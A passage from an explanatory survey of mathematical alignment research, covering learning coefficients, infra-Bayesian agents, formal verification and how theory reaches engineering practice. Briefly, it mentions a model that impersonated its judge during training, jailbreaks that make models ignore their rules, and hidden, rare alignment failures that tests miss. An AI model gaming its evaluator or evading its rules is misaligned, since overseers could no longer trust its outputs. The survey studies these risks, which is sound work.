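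Because the formula includes λ, the preferred solution can change suddenly as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ that is 5 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 points to its penalty and the lower λ subtracts about 35, so the formula favors the simpler solution. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 46, so it favors the more accurate one. This gives researchers a reason to look for distinct stages in neural network training.

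Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues defined a local version for a single trained network and estimated it with

λ ≈ (n/ln n)·(average loss at nearby weights − loss at the trained weights).

A program finds nearby weights by taking small, noisy training steps while a penalty pulls it back toward its starting point. With 50,000 examples, an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimated local learning coefficient of about 46. The estimates were accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true coefficients are known from theory. *From Global to Local* (2025) repeated this kind of test and found that samplers with step sizes like those of RMSProp and Adam did best.

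In an image-classifying network, Lau and colleagues found that larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum led to a lower local learning coefficient and higher accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to nearly zero in most of these runs, so it could not have revealed the difference. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient during training as small changes in structure and behavior appeared, and describes its results as "preliminary evidence" of a link between them.

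The largest doubt is whether Watanabe's theorem applies to how networks learn in practice. The theorem is about Bayesian learning, which considers all possible weights at once, while engineers use gradient descent. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open question. The theorem also describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit.

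The estimate itself is also uncertain. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that without known true values, which no language model has, it is hard to tell whether the sampling has run long enough and hard to tune its settings. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the estimate is meaningful near a local minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training may not have reached. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure, partly because it needs fewer samples and also applies far from a minimum.

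Even an exact coefficient would measure only how simple a solution is. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower coefficient, but the simpler solution may not be the one people intended. So far the coefficient is a research tool, and none of these papers reports a developer using it to train or approve a production model.

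## How could alignment designs derived from theory influence what engineers build?

Debate, MONA and singular learning theory each deal with one part of alignment. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has a broader program, the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that learn models of the world and use them to plan toward their goals. So far it has led to theorems and one small implementation, so the best evidence of how it could affect engineering comes from past cases of theory shaping practice.

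### Proof under stated assumptions

In cryptography, a typical proof shows that anyone who could break a code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Users then need to trust only that the problem is hard and that the program matches the proof. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes something similar for AI, in which researchers would prove that a design is aligned within a mathematical model, or at least state a precise conjecture and gather strong evidence for it.

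She adds that a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Engineers would still have to check that the proof's assumptions hold in the real system. For an aligned AI, this check might require knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It assumes that the true environment is among its hypotheses. No real agent can satisfy this assumption, because the world contains people and other AI systems that are as complicated as the agent.

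Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is a theory of learning for agents that cannot describe their environment exactly. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. A household robot, for example, could use exact probabilities for how a cup moves and a range of possibilities for what people will do.

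Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved regret bounds for such agents. Regret here is how far the agent's reward falls short of what the best policy could guarantee. In small MDPs with repeated episodes, their bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the earlier bound they compare it with grew with the two-thirds power. For a million episodes, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. Their algorithm is too slow to be practical, and they left open whether a fast one could have similar regret.

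*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only problems without changing states, such as bandits. In one test, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The world can be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses 1,000. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and judges each arm by how it does in the worse of the two worlds.

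| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. In safe worlds, choosing the worse arm loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 means about 99 such choices. The researchers included the trap among the agent's hypotheses, so the experiment tests a wrong prior, not an unforeseen danger. Aryal and colleagues say that extending the method to large problems and neural networks remains an open problem.

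### Three routes into practice

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy describes three ways the theory could affect real systems. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, use it to invent algorithms that people understand from the start, or use it as a model for heuristic algorithms that lack proofs.

**A theory of deep learning** would let researchers prove, or at least argue carefully for, claims about the systems engineers already build. Kosoy says that nobody can yet describe the class of functions that neural networks learn. Learning from data generated by another network can be infeasible, even if the learner's network could represent the answer exactly, so real data must have some property that makes learning possible. She guesses that this property is compositionality, meaning that the world consists of parts a learner can treat somewhat separately. This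 is a main focus of her research group, which had spent about $400,000 in a year when she asked for money to hire a third member in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*.

Larry Jackel's bet that people would understand large neural networks by 2000 shows how easy it is to underestimate the difficulty of understanding them. Theory has since done best on narrow questions, such as how the right step size changes with a network's width. An alignment proof would need a theory of how a network behaves in situations unlike its training, and the UK AI Security Institute gives this as a reason to fund learning theory. Its research agenda *Learning Theory* warns that a model may achieve a low training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.

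The support vector machine is a discouraging precedent for **algorithms that people understand from the start**. Kosoy calls its theory "basically solved", but engineers abandoned it for most image tasks once neural networks performed better. She also wants aligned systems powerful enough to defend against dangerous ones, so a safe but weaker algorithm would not be enough.

Differential privacy is the better precedent, since people accepted lower accuracy to get its guarantee. An aligned system as far behind its rivals as VaultGemma would probably need the backing of a law or a powerful customer. Kosoy's group hopes that compositional learning theory will lead to algorithms that can compete without such backing, but it has not done so yet.

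**Algorithms built by analogy** are the most common outcome in the nine cases. Kosoy's example is deep Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step it moves one entry toward

reward + γ·(highest estimated value in the next state).

Engineers are most likely to use an alignment design derived from theory the way they used Q-learning, by adapting the algorithm to settings its proof doesn't cover. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each step, it moves one entry part of the way toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The table converges to the true values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, so a correction for one game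 screen also changes the estimates for others, and the proof no longer applies. It still learned to play Atari games. Adam, AlphaZero's search rule and PPO have similar histories.

### Failures that tests may miss

The main objection to building aligned systems by analogy has four steps:

1. An algorithm built by analogy keeps the form of a proved one but loses the guarantee.
2. Engineers could accept this in the past because failures showed up in benchmarks, at a tolerable cost.
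3. Alignment failures may be rare, delayed or hidden.
4. Tests therefore cannot show whether the borrowed form still works where it matters, and the method is worth much less without its guarantee.

The nine cases support the claims that guarantees usually disappear and that benchmarks took their place. Adam can fail on simple problems, but an engineer who sees the training loss stall can change a setting and start again.

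Differential privacy was the exception. A program that adds too little noise runs normally and gives more accurate results, so it does better in ordinary tests than a correct one. Researchers found such faults only by deliberately attacking the programs. This is the best historical evidence for the objection, because engineers' usual methods failed when the fault was invisible in normal use.

Trial and error can deal with alignment failures that are easy to see. Kosoy expects companies to patch problems such as jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its rules, well enough for business. Rare failures are harder to find this way. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have a 1% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would take about three million. A failure that occurs only when a system has real power may never appear in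 a test. Kosoy argues that trial and error cannot fix a failure that kills everyone, because no one would be left to try again.

The last step goes too far if it means that a method is worth little without its guarantee. Kosoy compares theory to thermodynamics, which helps people design engines even when they don't calculate anything, because they know what heat, work and entropy are. Similarly, engineers working on contextual bandits who understood off-policy evaluation knew to log the probability of every choice. But a theory's concepts can also mislead, as when thinking in terms of capacity led researchers to expect that very large networks would overfit.

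Partial guarantees also help because other people can audit them, as they do in differential privacy. Engineers can audit one of MONA's conditions, for example, by checking whether the approval signal depends on what actually happened after a step. But an audit needs a precise claim, and "inspired by an aligned algorithm" is too vague to check.

Kosoy argues that without theory nobody can safely extend a trend to larger systems or new algorithms, because behavior may change abruptly beyond the measured range. Anyone who relies only on testing needs some reason to believe that future systems will resemble current ones. This is a good reason to want theory, but only theory that makes correct predictions. Researchers could check μP's predictions by training real models, but they can't check a theory of catastrophic failure that way until it is too late, so the evidence for it would have to come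 from smaller failures.

### Doubts about guarantees for the real world

Besides Kosoy's, another plan for proving AI systems safe is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks an AI system's outputs against both.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees apply to a simplified model and not to the world. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land safely or that a transistor would not fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time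 working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be vague as long as it is true. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part will not reach 60 degrees, where it would overheat. Sets of probability distributions, as in infra-Bayesianism, can express this vagueness. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with real measurements and hand control to a simpler backup system if they don't match.

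This answer is convincing for machines whose physical limits are known, but weaker for a system that talks to millions of people. A model that includes every way they might react might rule out almost nothing, like a vacuous bound, or make the system as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent that kept choosing the worse arm in safe worlds.

### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now prove hard theorems, and write computer-checked versions of long proofs, in days. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes language models refuting long-standing conjectures and solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. Such progress has already led the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to cancel £18 million of planned funding for training specialized models in Safeguarded AI, a program that aimed to put the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues into practice.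 According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models would probably gain the necessary skills anyway.

Checked proofs that were easy to produce would have helped in several earlier cases. A proof checker would have caught the errors in the proofs for Adam, AMSGrad, UCT and prover–estimator debate, though finding the error in Adam's proof changed little in practice. The clearest case of a better proof directly helping engineers is the moments accountant for private training, which depended on the good definition of privacy that Dwork and colleagues had already found.

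Alignment research often lacks adequate definitions. Suppose that in one possible world action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, and that in another world the results are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it does badly forever in one of these worlds, so no agent has low regret in both. A faster theorem prover cannot help, because the desired theorem is false, so someone has to find a better definition of doing well.

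Kosoy also considers an agent that earns a reward only by typing the right password. Guessing a 20-bit password takes about half a million tries on average, so the agent's regret can be far larger than it seems natural to hope when there are only 20 bits of information to learn. The natural definition fails again, although this world has no irreversible mistakes.

Proof was therefore a bottleneck for alignment, but not the main one. AI systems are now good at answering precise questions, such as whether a fast algorithm can match Appel and Kosoy's bound. Fast proofs can also improve definitions, since researchers can quickly find out what a definition implies and drop it if the results are absurd. But an AI system can prove many correct theorems about a bad definition of alignment. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's program, expects that as proofs become easier to produce,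 trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. Collas argues that the real product of mathematics was always human understanding, and that proofs are a by-product. If so, easier proofs will not by themselves give engineers the vocabulary that Kosoy hopes theory will provide.

### What made earlier theory easy to adopt

Engineers usually adopted ideas that took few lines of code. Thompson sampling needs one random draw per option, and PPO displaced TRPO partly because it was simpler. μP spread slowly because it was hard to implement. By this standard, MONA is a promising alignment method, since it changes only what the reward includes. Infra-Bayesian agents are far from meeting this standard, because each new type of problem needs its own way of representing beliefs.

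A method also had to run with little computation. Levy and Mansour's contextual bandit algorithm has an optimal regret bound but is far too slow for a busy website. Alignment methods often require more resources than they first appear to. Debate needs extra training steps, and MONA needs an overseer who can judge whether each step is a good idea.

The gain also had to be measurable. Boosting lowered test error and tree search won games, but a successful alignment method may only prevent failures that would have been rare anyway. Researchers can still measure its effect by testing on tasks where they know the right answer and the model in training does not. Google DeepMind used this kind of test to show that a critic stopped its model from impersonating the judge. Such tests can persuade engineers to adopt a method, but they cover only failures that researchers already know how to produce.

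When a method's benefit was hard to see, outside demand could still get it adopted, as the Census Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality did for differential privacy. Safeguarded AI began with the hope of creating similar demand for AI safety by building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the program has turned first to cybersecurity, where formal proofs have already had some success. In an earlier US military program, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.
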